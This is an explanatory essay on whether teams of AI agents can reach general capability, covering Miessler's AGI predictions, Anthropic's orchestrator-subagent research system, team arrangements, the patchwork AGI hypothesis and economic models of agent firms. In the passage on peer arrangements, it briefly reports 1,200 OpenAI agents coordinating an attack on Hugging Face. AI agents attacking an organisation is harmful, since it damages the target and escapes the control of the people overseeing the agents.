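# Can Coordinated Networks of AI Agents Reach Human-Level General Capability?

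## What does it mean for a network of AI agents to reach human-level general capability?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches people across a wide range of intellectual tasks. Researchers disagree about how wide that range must be, how well a system must perform within it, what test would show that it qualifies, and what form it will take. People usually picture a single very capable model, descended from those behind today's chatbots, that can do alone whatever an educated person can do at a desk. Others expect a network of AI agents, each with its own limits, that split the work and are offered to customers as one product. In a strong version of this view, called the patchwork AGI hypothesis, the network can be general even though no single agent in it is.

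### From a model to a department

A *model*, such as GPT-5, is a trained neural network that takes in text or other data and produces output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) classes ChatGPT as a *system* because it combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software.

A model's *scaffold*, or harness, is the ordinary software around it that gives it tools, memory and instructions. When the scaffold also gives the model a goal and runs it in a loop, the result is an *AI agent*. The model proposes a step, such as a database search, and the scaffold carries it out and returns the result. The model then proposes the next step. An agent can take many steps without a person directing each one.

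Customer service at a bank shows what changes when several agents share the work. Suppose a customer writes that the bank has charged her card twice. One agent could handle the whole case: read the message, look up the account, compare the two payments, issue the refund and write the reply. But a bank gets thousands of such messages in many languages, and some involve fraud or the customer's own mistake. Daniel Miessler, a security engineer and essayist, describes a department of agents for this kind of work in *Why We'll Have AGI by 2025-2028* (2023). A top-level agent holds the goal of the whole department, and an agent below it runs the sub-departments. Below that, teams of agents deal with customers, and each team specialises in a region, a language and certain kinds of question. The teams may have slightly different goals, but every tier takes its direction from the tier above.

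Such a department is a *multi-agent system*, meaning two or more agents that divide, exchange or check work towards a common goal. Bengio and colleagues also use the term for agents that compete. An agent that splits a job, hands out the parts and assembles the results is an *orchestrator*. An agent that does one part and reports back is a *subagent*. If the bank buys the department as a single product, with one place to send instructions and one stream of reports, that product is a *composite system*.

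That last term describes how the buyer deals with the agents and leaves out a common arrangement. An employee who opens five agents in five windows, gives each a piece of a report and pastes the answers together has done the orchestrator's job herself. If the report is good, that is evidence about a person working with agents, but much weaker evidence about what the agents would have produced without her.

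### Miessler's argument

Miessler published his essay on November 9, 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release. He was responding to people who doubted that AGI was close because they could not imagine one model doing everything. He argued that they should have been looking for a system instead of a single component.

Miessler starts his argument with organisations, saying that ant colonies are more powerful than ants, families than fathers, and companies than employees. He attributes this to structure as well as numbers: objectives at different levels, a division of labour, and members whose separate roles serve a shared goal. In the newsletter copy of the essay, he adds that no single ant has to become a colony, nor any single worker as capable as a company.

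Miessler's observation is fair, but his argument needs an example of a general whole made of parts that are not general, and he doesn't give one. An ant colony produces complex behaviour from simple members, but it can do only a narrow range of tasks. A company can take on almost any kind of work, but it consists of people who are already generally intelligent. These examples make the idea plausible, though experiments are needed to show whether it works for AI agents.

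His next premise, which he illustrates with the customer service department, is that developers can organise AI agents as companies organise people. In 2023 this was a design on paper, and he gave no working example.

He then argues that the buyer, the manager who controls the system, gives it goals, gets reports from it and checks its progress exactly as with an employee, and has no reason to care what is inside. Miessler (2025) later put this most bluntly in *Functional vs. Technical AGI*, writing that it would not matter if the apparent worker were really 319 different models under elaborate orchestration, because a person would have lost the job either way.

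The remaining premise is Miessler's definition of AGI as an AI system capable of replacing a knowledge worker on the average US salary. A knowledge worker is someone whose job is mainly to handle information, such as an analyst, a programmer or a lawyer. He took the salary, $87,342, from a Payscale study of 302 salary profiles for such workers.

From these premises, he concludes that AGI will arrive as a system of agents, and sooner than most people think (he gave it a 60% chance for 2025 and 90% for 2028). The first claim here, that a system of agents *could* meet the definition, follows if agents can fill the roles. The second is that a system will meet it *before* any single model does. The essay gives little support for this beyond the author's expectation, and it is harder to defend because whatever makes a single model better also makes a better subagent.

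### From "enough AI" to "AGI just happened"

Miessler (2025) tried to fill that gap fifteen months later in *We have Enough AI for AGI*, a post of February 15, 2025. He distinguished the race to make models smarter from the race to build the orchestration that makes them act like a general intelligence, and held that the second no longer depended on the first. He argued that the models of 2024, properly coordinated and turned into products, would be enough even if all progress on models stopped the next day.

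By then he had also divided AGI into two types. "Functional AGI" was a system that could replace a knowledge worker. "Technical AGI" was one that could generalise what it knew to challenges it had never seen, though he said he did not feel qualified to define it exactly. A year later, in *We Are Confusing Two Types of AGI*, Miessler (2026) renamed them Soft and Hard AGI. He predicted that in 2026 or 2027 companies would be able to buy a product that goes through orientation like a new employee, takes instructions from a manager, works with the team and delivers results.

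On July 9, Miessler (2026) wrote in *I Think AGI Just Happened* that he was 85% sure AGI had arrived with Claude Tag, a product the AI company Anthropic had launched on June 23.

Claude Tag puts Anthropic's model Claude into Slack, a workplace chat program. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026), anyone in a channel can address a request to @Claude, which breaks the task into stages, works through them with the tools an administrator has connected, and posts the result in the thread. Claude can also remember what it has learned in the channel and schedule work for itself over hours or days. Claude Tag did all this with an existing model, Opus 4.8. Cat Wu, Anthropic's head of product for Claude Code, acknowledged in an interview for CNA's *Anthropic launches Claude Tag in Slack with plans for wider rollout* that many of the capabilities already existed, but she thought being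 able to tag the agent like a coworker was powerful.

For Miessler, this mattered because companies had wanted to replace workers with AI but had not known how. The AI lacked tools and context, and nobody could say exactly what the work was. In *Anthropic launches Claude Tag, a tool that works like a virtual employee*, Nolan (2026) lists similar reasons for slow adoption: untrained staff, company data scattered across separate teams, and worries about leaks. If these were the obstacles, a product that removes them could matter as much as a better model.

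It is less clear that Claude Tag bears out the 2023 essay, which predicted tiers of agents that are general only in combination. According to Anthropic's product documentation, *How Claude Tag works*, each Slack thread starts one working session in its own sandbox (an isolated computing environment), and sessions in the same channel do not share their state directly. There is no top-level agent with departments under it. A session may still involve several agents out of users' sight, because it runs on the same engine as Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which according to its documentation can pass a side task to a subagent that works separately and returns only a summary. But the visible division of labour is between people. Employees choose the tasks, redirect the work by replying in the thread, and decide what to do with the result. So what Miessler welcomed in 2026 looks more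 like one capable agent with good access to a company's files and tools than like an ant colony. It supports his view that the product matters more than the model, but gives little support to the view that many limited agents add up to a general one.

The evidence behind the announcement was also thin. Miessler had read the documentation and watched an Anthropic webinar, but he reported no trial in which the product took over anyone's job. Anthropic reports that its internal version creates 65% of its product team's code, but that figure measures a share of one team's output, not how many jobs a system can hold. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly digest of AI news, described Claude Tag much more matter-of-factly in *AI #174* (2026), as a new way to have Claude join a company's Slack and do coding work on request.

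### One job, but a whole job

Miessler calls his own bar low, and in several ways it is. A system has to replace only one worker in one occupation. He points out that a bank hiring a head of customer service would not choose someone who had spent a career running accounting teams, so the customer service system need not do accounting either; the bank can "hire" another system for that. In August, ten weeks before this November essay, Miessler (2023) had set a much higher bar in *Why and How I Believe We'll Attain AGI by 2025-2028*, which required a system that could handle *any* intelligence-based task at least as well as an average professional in the field.

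Miessler's own example, customer service, pays even less. Customer service representatives earn $46,590 a year on average, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Annual mean wages for the largest occupations, May 2025* (2026). That is a little over half of the $87,342 in his definition and well below the $69,770 average for all occupations. Pay is only a rough guide to how hard a job is to automate, but a bank could replace all its customer service representatives without yet having replaced the worker Miessler describes.

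A system for one occupation may seem to be just narrow AI, which he contrasts with AGI at the start of the essay. He spells out his answer only in 2026, arguing that the job itself requires generality. Even a basic office role involves dozens or hundreds of unrelated small tasks a week, and anything that can handle them all must be fairly general. That is reasonable, but it removes much of what made his standard easier to meet. If the variety of the job is what makes the system count as AGI, then the system has to handle that variety, and cannot pass by doing only the predictable four-fifths of the work.

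This reading sets a demanding standard. *RAID (Real World AI Definitions)* (Miessler, 2024) defines levels of worker replacement by comparison with a US knowledge worker earning $80,000 in 2022. At the lowest level, the system makes frequent mistakes that people must fix, often gets confused, and needs extensive retooling for a new goal. Miessler already calls this AGI, provided the system is worth having despite these problems. Two levels higher, at full replacement, the system makes no more mistakes than the employee, gets confused no more often, adapts as easily to a new direction, joins meetings and receives performance reviews. Someone who announces that "AGI" has arrived could mean either level, and the difference would matter a great deal to an employer.

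Miessler's 2026 post illustrates the difficulty with a story about Chris, an administrator with 13 years at his company. His new manager asks Claude to read every email, document, chat message and meeting transcript Chris has left, list the tasks he did, and schedule them all to run automatically. Thirty-seven minutes later, Claude reports that the work is covered: three reports a week, 48 emails, the coordination of 18 meetings, and several things Chris never learned to do well. The story treats a job as the list of tasks that can be recovered from its records, but records are a poor guide to some of what a coordinator does. They may not show the pointless meeting he quietly dropped, or the colleague who asks him things in the corridor because he remembers how the last reorganisation went.

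Miessler partly concedes this. Later in the same post, he lists encouraging others, collaborating creatively, thinking of new products and delighting customers as things people can still do that Claude cannot. If an average knowledge worker's job includes those things, a system that can't do them has not replaced the worker. He seems to think many workers' jobs don't include them, and he describes people who clock in "dead-eyed" and do the minimum. So the dispute is partly about what average office work is like, which no test of an AI system will settle.

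"Replace" is also ambiguous. A company can eliminate Chris's job, have Claude write the reports and give the rest of his work to his colleagues. Chris has lost his job, which is the outcome Miessler cares about, but the system never did all of his work. Layoffs alone would therefore be weak evidence that a system had met the standard.

### Three questions that can come apart

Miessler's claim combines three questions. The first is whether a team adds capability, meaning that several agents can do what none of them could do alone, or what a single agent could not do with the same resources. The second is whether the team is reliable enough to replace a worker, where *reliability* means how consistently a system succeeds at tasks it is able to do. The third is whether the result should be called AGI.

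The bank could get any combination of answers. Its tiers of agents might resolve disputes that no single agent can, but get one in ten wrong with no sign of which, so the bank would have to pay people to check them all. One agent with good access to the bank's records might handle the disputes dependably by itself, replacing the worker without any contribution from the team. Or the whole department might run for years without human staff but be unable to prepare a set of accounts. Such a department would be AGI by the definition in Miessler's November 2023 essay, but not by the one he had published that August.

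## How does a team of AI agents turn one request into one finished product?

A bicycle maker is thinking of selling electric cargo bikes in Europe. A manager asks an AI product for a report on market size, the main competitors, their prices, and government subsidies for buyers. Later that morning she gets one document with its sources attached. If a team of agents produced it, she hasn't seen the agents or anything they passed to each other.

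Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 13, 2025) describes an early team of this kind, the Research feature in Claude. The models and some of the limits it describes are now out of date, but the steps are still a good guide to how an orchestrator and its subagents would handle the cargo bikes.

### Splitting the job

The request first reaches the orchestrator, which Anthropic calls the lead agent. It drafts a plan and saves a copy outside its *context window*, the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once. In 2025 that window held 200,000 tokens (a token is a short piece of text, about three-quarters of an English word on average), and the system cut off any text beyond that limit. Without the copy, the orchestrator could lose its plan during a long job.

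Next it divides the work. A sensible split, based on the request, is one subagent each for market size, competitors, prices and subsidies. But the agents on competitors and prices will probably read many of the same manufacturers' pages. Also, no agent is assigned to check whether the bikes sell mainly where subsidies are high, which may be what the bicycle maker most needs to know.

Each subagent starts with a fresh context window and sees only its brief. Anthropic found that a brief needs an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and clear task limits. At first the orchestrator wrote briefs as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent then researched the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. "Find cargo bike prices" could cause the same problems. A usable brief would ask for the list price, including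 tax, of the five best-selling models in each of three countries, taken from the manufacturers' own sites, with a link and a date for each. It would also tell the subagent not to research subsidies.

The orchestrator also has to choose how many subagents to start, and early versions sometimes launched 50 for a simple question. Anthropic's engineers therefore wrote rules of thumb into its instructions: one agent making three to ten tool calls for a simple fact, two to four subagents for a comparison, and perhaps more than ten for complex research. So people had worked out much of how the model should divide up each job.

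### What gets lost on the way back

The subagents work at the same time, each searching, reading and refining its next search. The one on prices might read 17 web pages, about 50,000 tokens, and send back a 2,000-token summary. This compression lets the orchestrator draw on far more text than its own context window could hold, but it also loses information. The subagent will probably keep the price and the link, but it may leave out a footnote explaining that the price excludes the battery, and the orchestrator would then have no sign that the footnote existed. The subagent may also report a trade association's rough guess at the size of the market as a plain number, without mentioning the uncertainty.

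In Anthropic's 2025 system, subagents could not coordinate with each other, and the orchestrator could not redirect them while they worked. The orchestrator waited for each batch of subagents to finish before continuing. If the subsidies agent found that a country had just cut its grants, the market size agent would keep quoting forecasts based on those grants.

Researchers at Stanford University see these handoffs as the basic weakness of teams. According to The Decoder's *Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute*, they argue that every handoff may drop something relevant, whereas a single agent keeps everything in one continuous line of reasoning. Anthropic compares this to a game of telephone and offers a partial remedy, in which the subagent saves its full output, such as a price table, as a file and sends the orchestrator only a reference to it. The table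 can then reach the report without another agent rewriting it. But the file holds only what the subagent wrote down, so the footnote about the battery is still missing.

### Merging, checking and trying again

Once the orchestrator has the four sets of findings, it decides whether they are enough. Suppose one subagent reports sales of 300,000 bikes a year, but another's figures for the main competitors add up to half that. One source may include bikes without motors. The orchestrator can start another subagent to check, and then combine everything into one report.

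In Anthropic's system, a separate citation agent then searches the source documents for the passage that supports each claim in the report. This helps when a claim has no source, but much less when the source is bad. Human testers noticed that early agents kept choosing content farms, websites written mainly to rank well in searches, over better sources such as academic papers. The engineers added advice on source quality to the agents' instructions.

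Other failures happen partway through a job. For example, a search tool may return an error, and starting over would waste the work already done. Anthropic's scaffold saves checkpoints from which a job can resume, retries failed calls, and tells the agent when a tool isn't working so that the agent can try another approach.

Niranjan Balasubramanian, a computer scientist at Stony Brook University, argues in IBM's *When one AI model isn't enough* that separate roles also make mistakes easier to trace. If the prices are wrong, an engineer can start with the agent that looked them up. She may also have to check the orchestrator, because Anthropic found that small changes to it could unpredictably change how the subagents behaved.

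### What the report costs

To see where a team uses its tokens, suppose the report needs 60 web pages of 3,000 tokens each. One agent can read them all, or four subagents can divide them up, accidentally reading eight pages twice. Either way, a checker then reads the report and the 20 pages it cites.

| Tokens read or written | One agent | Orchestrator and four subagents |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | 2,000 | 2,000 |
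| Four briefs, each written once and read once | 0 | 4,000 |
| Web pages | 180,000 | 204,000 |
| Four sets of findings, each written once and read once | 0 | 16,000 |
| Final report | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Citation check | 66,000 | 66,000 |
| **Total** | **254,000** | **298,000** |

The team uses 17% more tokens than the single agent, and over half of the extra comes from pages it reads twice. If one subagent misreads its brief and has to start over, the team uses another 56,000 tokens, which brings its total to 39% more than the single agent's.

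This way of counting makes the single agent look more efficient than it is, because a model reprocesses its whole context window at every step. If an agent opens one page per step, reading 60 pages in one window takes about 5.5 million input tokens, while reading 17 pages in each of four windows takes about 1.8 million in total. Providers usually charge less for repeated text, so the saving in money is smaller, but dividing up the reading need not be expensive in itself. The single agent would also finish with about 188,000 tokens in its window, close to the 2025 limit.

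Real teams of agents cost more than single agents, largely because they do more work. In Anthropic's data, a single agent typically used about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and a team used about 15 times as many. That makes a team nearly four times as expensive as a single agent, but these figures are typical for each kind of system and don't compare the two on the same task.

The extra resources came with better answers. On Anthropic's internal set of research questions, a team with Claude Opus 4 as orchestrator and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2%. This is a relative gain, so a rise from 40 points to 76 would be about that much. One question asked for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team divided the work and found the answers, while the single agent searched step by step and failed.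 The task is almost ideal for a team because each company's board can be researched separately.

Anthropic attributed the gain mainly to the number of tokens a team can use. On BrowseComp, an OpenAI test of how well agents find obscure information online, token use alone accounted for 80% of the variation in performance. A single agent allowed the same number of tokens might therefore have done as well, as was usually the case in the Stanford experiments.

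Anthropic recommended teams of agents for valuable tasks that split easily into separate parts. It thought most programming was a poor fit because its parts depend on each other. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) had doubted that running several prompts was worth the trouble when one careful prompt would usually work, but Anthropic's post changed his mind, and he wrote that he was now "sold" on such systems.

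### Other ways to arrange a team

An orchestrator suits the cargo bike report because nobody can predict what the first searches will find. If the company wanted the same report every month, a *fixed pipeline* would be easier to test and probably cheaper. Ordinary software would send the job through the same stages each time, with one agent collecting prices, the next putting them in a table and another writing the commentary. But a mistake at the first stage can pass through all the others, and no agent can change the sequence when something unexpected happens.

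When most of the facts are known but hard to interpret, *debate* may be more useful. One agent argues that the company should enter the market, another argues that it should not, and each has to answer the other before a third agent decides. The Decoder reports that debate was the strongest overall of the five team arrangements in the Stanford study. But agents running on the same model may share a wrong assumption, and then neither side will challenge it.

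A team can also make *several attempts* at the whole job and let a judge choose the best. This works well when a good answer is easier to recognise than to produce, as with a program that either passes or fails its tests. When Anthropic tested its research system, it used a model as a judge to score reports on accuracy, citations, completeness, source quality and tool use. Such a judge can spot a missing section, but it would have to do some research of its own to decide which of three different market sizes is right.

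*Peers* have no orchestrator and coordinate through a shared message board or shared files. If the cargo bike agents worked this way, news of the cut in grants could reach the agent working on market size at once. But every agent has more messages to read, and two agents may interfere with each other's work.

In the best-known case, OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. According to the newsletter Pathways AI, 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a message board. Agents became leaders mostly because of what they had found and shared, and some directed subagents of their own, so the two arrangements can mix. The Indian Express' *What a group of AI agents talked about* describes agents telling each other to "hold" or "go" to avoid interfering with each other's work.

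### From designed teams to trained teams

Nobody had assigned those agents their roles, which was a big change from the usual practice. Developers had typically decided in advance what each agent did and which agent it reported to. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who had earlier built AI that played poker and the board game Diplomacy, had long thought that practice misguided. As the newsletter Understanding AI recounts, he thought the field's methods needed too much handholding and would not scale. In June 2025, in Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, he compared the AIs of the time to cavemen because they worked in isolation.

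In Anthropic's 2025 system, engineers noticed that the orchestrator started too many subagents and wrote a rule against it. Agents can also learn to coordinate through training, in which they attempt many tasks and whatever behaviour led to good results is strengthened. That can include asking for help at the right moment or leaving another agent alone. OpenAI now trains its models alongside other agents some of the time. Brown says the company gives them tools for sending messages and encourages them to reach goals together.

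Brown called this "a very difficult thing to train". OpenAI had trained its earlier reasoning models to work through problems alone and at length before answering. Messages from other agents disrupted that reasoning, and the models tended to go back to working solo. Training could make this habit worse. At first, agents write poor messages and make poor use of those they receive, so an agent that ignores the others may get better results. Training would then reinforce ignoring them, and the messages would not improve. Brown's main explanation for how OpenAI got past the problem is that its models became more general and more powerful. According to Understanding AI, he did not say what else had changed.

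Trained teams still lose some efficiency when they split up the work. Noam Brown told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Noam Brown*, 2026) that a team is a way to do more thinking in parallel when nobody wants to wait years for one agent to finish, but that it is less efficient because no single agent has all the context. 许's Chinese account of the interview, *88小时抵一个人思考4000年！*, also lists duplicated work and communication as losses, but notes that the agents can set up their own division of labour, checks and hierarchy.

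For a year, Ethan Mollick, who teaches and studies management, told readers of his newsletter, One Useful Thing, that they would need to design groups of agents much as they would build a company. In autumn 2026 he admitted that he had been wrong, and called it a case of the "bitter lesson", the repeated discovery in AI that better learning systems and more computing overtake rules that people worked out by hand. When he asked Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to brainstorm ideas for his next post, it started three agents without any instructions on how to organise them. It started thirteen after he sketched three teams in a few sentences (brainstormers, researchers and a panel of readers).

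The larger group did follow an outline that Mollick had supplied, and he had chosen a mode that tells the model it may delegate. He says he does not know how well self-organised agents cope with the long, unglamorous work that takes up most of an organisation's time. A Minecraft test gives some reason for doubt. Researchers gave 50 agents running OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol three hours to build a thriving civilisation. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’* reports that the colony survived but never flourished, and that four agents spent 11 minutes appointing a "sole fertilizer operator" for one piece of bone meal on one block of wheat.

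### What customers can buy

林 (2026), in *OpenAI 刚把多 Agent 做成产品*, described OpenAI's developer conference on September 29, 2026 as the point when teams of agents moved from a research capability into the company's main products. But the new product, Dots, looks like one assistant to its user. OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of the launch post, presents a Dot as an always-on agent that runs on the GPT-6 Astra model, has its own cloud computer and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* suggests jobs such as a presentation for which the Dot gathers data and customer feedback, investigates what has changed and keeps the slides up to date. The cargo bike report is a similar job.

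There is good evidence that a Dot can act as an orchestrator. *OpenAI DevDay 2026* (Shivam, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that Dots can delegate some work to subagents. Engadget's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users* adds that a Dot can start a separate thread in ChatGPT Work or Codex to do a job. In *Vibe Check*, Shipper (2026) tested an early version and talked to his Dot while it ran other ChatGPT threads for him. The product did not hide its separate parts very well, and he and the Dot both became confused about whether the Dot should work on its own computer, in his browser or in a thread it had started.

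It is harder to tell how much of the work a team does. A Dot that passes a whole presentation to one other agent has delegated the job without dividing it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Ortiz (*Dots opens up*, 2026) that Dots were available only on the more expensive Pro plan at first partly because they need so much computing. That doesn't show a team is at work, because a single agent that is always on could also use a lot of computing. *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that each user had one primary Dot at launch and that OpenAI planned to let people run several together later.

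Perplexity Computer, from the AI search company Perplexity, comes closer to the textbook arrangement. According to IBM, it splits a job among specialised agents, which work simultaneously and report back. This division of labour is part of the advertised design, which is some evidence that it exists but little evidence of how well it works. IBM engineer Aaron Baughman cited Perplexity's promise of "fully autonomous project management" as an example of overpromising.

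The case for a team is weakest for Muse, Meta's personal agent. Mollick says his Muse agent noticed that an airline credit was about to expire and, when he asked, contacted the airline to request an extension. One agent with access to his accounts could do all of that. Meta may well use a team behind Muse, but neither Mollick nor The Indian Express mentions one.

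## Why might a group of agents be more capable than any of its members?

### Older forms of the idea

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, argued in *The Society of Mind* (1986) that a human mind consists of many small processes, none of them intelligent by itself. He called these processes agents, but they were far simpler than AI agents, and one might only grasp a toy block. If he was right, the brain is a general system made of parts that are not general, which is the example missing from Miessler's essay. But evolution shaped those parts together, so Minsky's theory doesn't show that separately built programs would combine as well.

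Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, applied a similar idea to software in 2019 under the name comprehensive AI services. According to *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), he thought superintelligent capabilities were more likely to come from many coordinated services, each with a bounded task, than from one all-purpose agent.

In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described *collective superintelligence*, a large network of smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing mind. These smaller intellects could be ordinary people, who are already generally intelligent. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) also assumes generally intelligent members, and treats coordination among them as a path from AGI to superintelligence. The patchwork AGI hypothesis makes a stronger claim because it doesn't assume the members are generally intelligent.

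### What a patchwork would need

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind set out the hypothesis in December 2025. They start from the observation that AI ability is uneven. A model may reason at doctoral level on a hard problem and then make an embarrassing mistake on an easy one. If different agents have different gaps, a group can cover many of them by sending each task to the agent best equipped for it.

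For a group of agents to be more capable than any of its members, the members need complementary skills. Developers can create such agents even from a single model, because a scaffold built for one field often makes an agent better in that field and worse in others. Companies also have little reason to pay for the most capable model on tasks that a cheaper specialist can do well enough.

The agents also need shared protocols, or they cannot find each other and exchange work. Tomašev and colleagues point to the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools and data, and to Agent2Agent, which lets agents send each other requests. Finally, handing work over has to be cheap. If every new agent needs weeks of integration and legal review, companies will connect few of them and general capability will come later, if at all. Tomašev and colleagues compare this to electricity, which firms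 had to reorganise around before they benefited from it. If common standards bring the cost of connecting agents close to zero, the network could grow very quickly.

Their main example is a financial analysis. One agent finds market news and company filings, another extracts the figures, a third runs code to look for trends, and an orchestrator writes the summary. They say the group has a capability that none of its members has. That is true in their setup, but mostly because each agent has only one of the tools. A single agent with search, a document reader and a place to run code might well write the same report. To support the hypothesis, an example would need to show a group doing something that one agent could not do even with all the group's tools.

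Tomašev and colleagues think the change could be gradual, or it could be sudden if, for example, a better orchestrator made an existing network much more capable. *Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a mathematical model of agent populations. In the model, an operator can push a group across a threshold just by improving how messages travel, and tests of the individual agents would show no change.

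Tomašev and colleagues would call a network a patchwork AGI if it routinely solved tasks none of its members could solve alone, across enough fields to count as general. The agents could hire people for narrow or physical jobs and still qualify in a weaker sense, as long as the agents set the goals and coordinated the work. The employee's five agents in five windows would not qualify, because she does both herself.

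Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026), also at Google, make the case in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* by comparing societies of agents to multicellular life and human culture, where cooperation produced new abilities. But the DeepMind researchers themselves see no convincing evidence that a patchwork AGI exists yet, and accept that AGI may still arrive as a single model, according to the December Russian news report *Учёные Google DeepMind предложили готовить защиту от коллективного сверхинтеллекта* (2026).

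### Why not train one model to do everything?

A single large model could, in principle, learn everything the specialists know. Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this would have a drawback, which they call the "average trap". Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to minimise its average error across all tasks. If different tasks need different parameters, the model ends up with a compromise between them.

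Suppose a model has one parameter and two equally common tasks. Translation works best when the parameter is 0 and arithmetic when it is 4, and the error on each task is the square of the distance from its best setting. The best compromise is 2, which gives an error of 4 on each task, while two specialists set to 0 and 4 would make no error. If the arithmetic error is instead three times the squared distance, the best compromise moves to 3, and the translation error rises to 9.

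Liao and colleagues also argue that specialists need far less training data. In their formulas, the data required grows exponentially with the number of dimensions in a problem, roughly the number of things that can vary independently. With constants left out, a generalist facing ten dimensions needs about 10 billion examples to bring its error down to 0.1, while five specialists facing two dimensions each need about 2,500 in total.

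Such a huge gap depends on generous assumptions. The tasks have to separate cleanly, a router has to send nearly every task to the right specialist, and the generalist has to learn without exploiting any structure in the problem. Real models do exploit it. Some, called *mixtures of experts*, route each piece of text to specialised parts of one network. Liao and colleagues reasonably take the success of these models as support for routing, but it also shows that a developer can get some of the benefits of specialisation inside a single model. The average trap should also weaken as models grow, because a network with billions of parameters can use different ones for translation and arithmetic.

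Even by their own account, more specialists are not always better. Each specialist has to cover too much if there are too few, but the router makes more mistakes if there are too many. For a router built from a neural network, their bound on the error rate grows with the square root of the number of agents. Going from four agents to sixteen would double the bound, unless the router had more examples to learn from.

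### A layer that checks the work

Edward Chang, a computer scientist at Stanford University, thinks language models mainly lack control over the patterns they have already learned. His paper *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories* (Chang, 2026), first posted in December 2025, describes a language model as a vast store of patterns that produces fast, automatic answers. He proposes adding a slower layer on top, with four levels. This layer would select the patterns relevant to a task, check that the reasoning supports the answer, keep track of earlier commitments, and determine when the system should answer, revise or refuse.

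One of his demonstrations shows how much depends on picking the right pattern. He gave models two examples in which a minus sign meant addition, such as 7 − 4 = 11, and then asked for 8 − 3. Every leading model he tested could subtract, but after seeing the examples they all added and answered 11.

Chang's evidence for checking comes from 100 maths problems with misleading hints. GPT-5.1 followed the false hint 11.4% of the time, sometimes after working out the right answer. Chang then added a coordination system in which a separate judge compares the reasoning with the answer and orders another attempt if they conflict. The rate fell to zero, but the system also rejected 12% of valid hints. This is a small test of Chang's own method, and zero failures in 100 attempts is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%.

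Chang makes a falsifiable prediction. The leading models he tested scored at least 96% on a safety measure for simple causal questions, but between 20% and 75% on counterfactual ones (what would have happened if something had been different). He predicts that without an external coordination layer, neither larger models nor more training in reasoning will bring the two scores within 10 points of each other.

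If he is right, a team could outperform its members even when they are all identical, because one can catch what another failed to check. He accepts that coordination cannot supply knowledge the model never learned. The judge also may not have to be another agent, since a single agent that compared its reasoning with its answer before replying might get much of the same benefit.

### The coder and the writer

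*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, Google DeepMind, October 2026) presents an economic model of firms that can employ people, AI agents or both. The model treats skills and coordination separately. In the paper's main example, every worker has one score each for coding, writing and coordination.

A coder scores 9 for coding and 1 for writing, and a writer scores the reverse. To find a team's *competence*, the model averages each skill across the members and takes the harmonic mean of the two averages:

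competence = 2 ÷ (1/coding + 1/writing)

The coder alone has a competence of 2 ÷ (1/9 + 1/1) = 1.8, and so does the writer. As a pair, they average 5 in each skill, so their competence is 5. Two coders still average 9 and 1, so their competence stays at 1.8.

The harmonic mean produces this gain because it heavily penalises a weak skill. With an ordinary average, the coder alone and the pair would both score 5. The model therefore assumes a job that needs both skills, such as selling a program with a manual. A customer who wants only code would do better to hire the coder alone. A single worker who scored 6 for both skills would be more competent than the pair.

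Coordination determines how large a team should be. In the formula below, m is the number of members, φ is the strength of the gains from dividing up work, and y* is the team's average coordination score:

output per member = competence × e^(φm/(1+m)) × (1+m)^(y*) ÷ (1+m)

The exponential term represents the division of labour, which helps a lot at first and then levels off. The next term is what members gain by building on each other's work. Dividing by 1 + m represents the attention that each member has to spread across the others. When y* is below 1, the cost in attention eventually wins, and output per member peaks at a team size of

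m* = φ/(1 − y*) − 1

Imas and colleagues set φ at 1.75 and give their specialists a coordination score of 0.75. The best size is then 1.75/0.25 − 1 = 6. Their formulas give the following results for other coordination scores, with competence fixed at 5.

| Coordination score (y*) | Best team size (m*) | Output per member at that size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2.5 | 9.3 |
| 0.75 | 6 | 13.8 |
| 0.90 | 16.5 | 19.6 |
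| 0.95 | 34 | 22.9 |
| 0.99 | 174 | 27.1 |

More competence would raise the values in the last column but leave the best group size unchanged. Near the top of the scale, a small improvement in coordination greatly changes the best group size but has much less effect on each member's output.

The example also includes a coordinator who scores only 1 for coding and 1 for writing, but 0.97 for coordination. Alone, she would produce about 2.3 units, but when she joins six specialists, the team's output rises from about 83 to 91. She would rank last on a test of individual skill, yet she adds over three times as much to the team as she could produce alone. An orchestrator that is mediocre at the work itself might be valuable for the same reason.

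### What happens above 1

Once y* passes 1, each new member helps the others' work more than it distracts from it. A bigger team then always produces more per member, so there is no longer a best size. This happens even though the members are no better at coding or writing than before. With competence at 5 and coordination at 1.05, a team of 1,000 produces about 41 units per member, and a team of a million produces about 57.

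Imas and colleagues call such AI *supercooperative*. They find that a single giant firm of AI agents would take over nearly all production if the market were large enough to absorb everything it made. In a small market, limited demand would keep firms smaller, and some people would keep their jobs.

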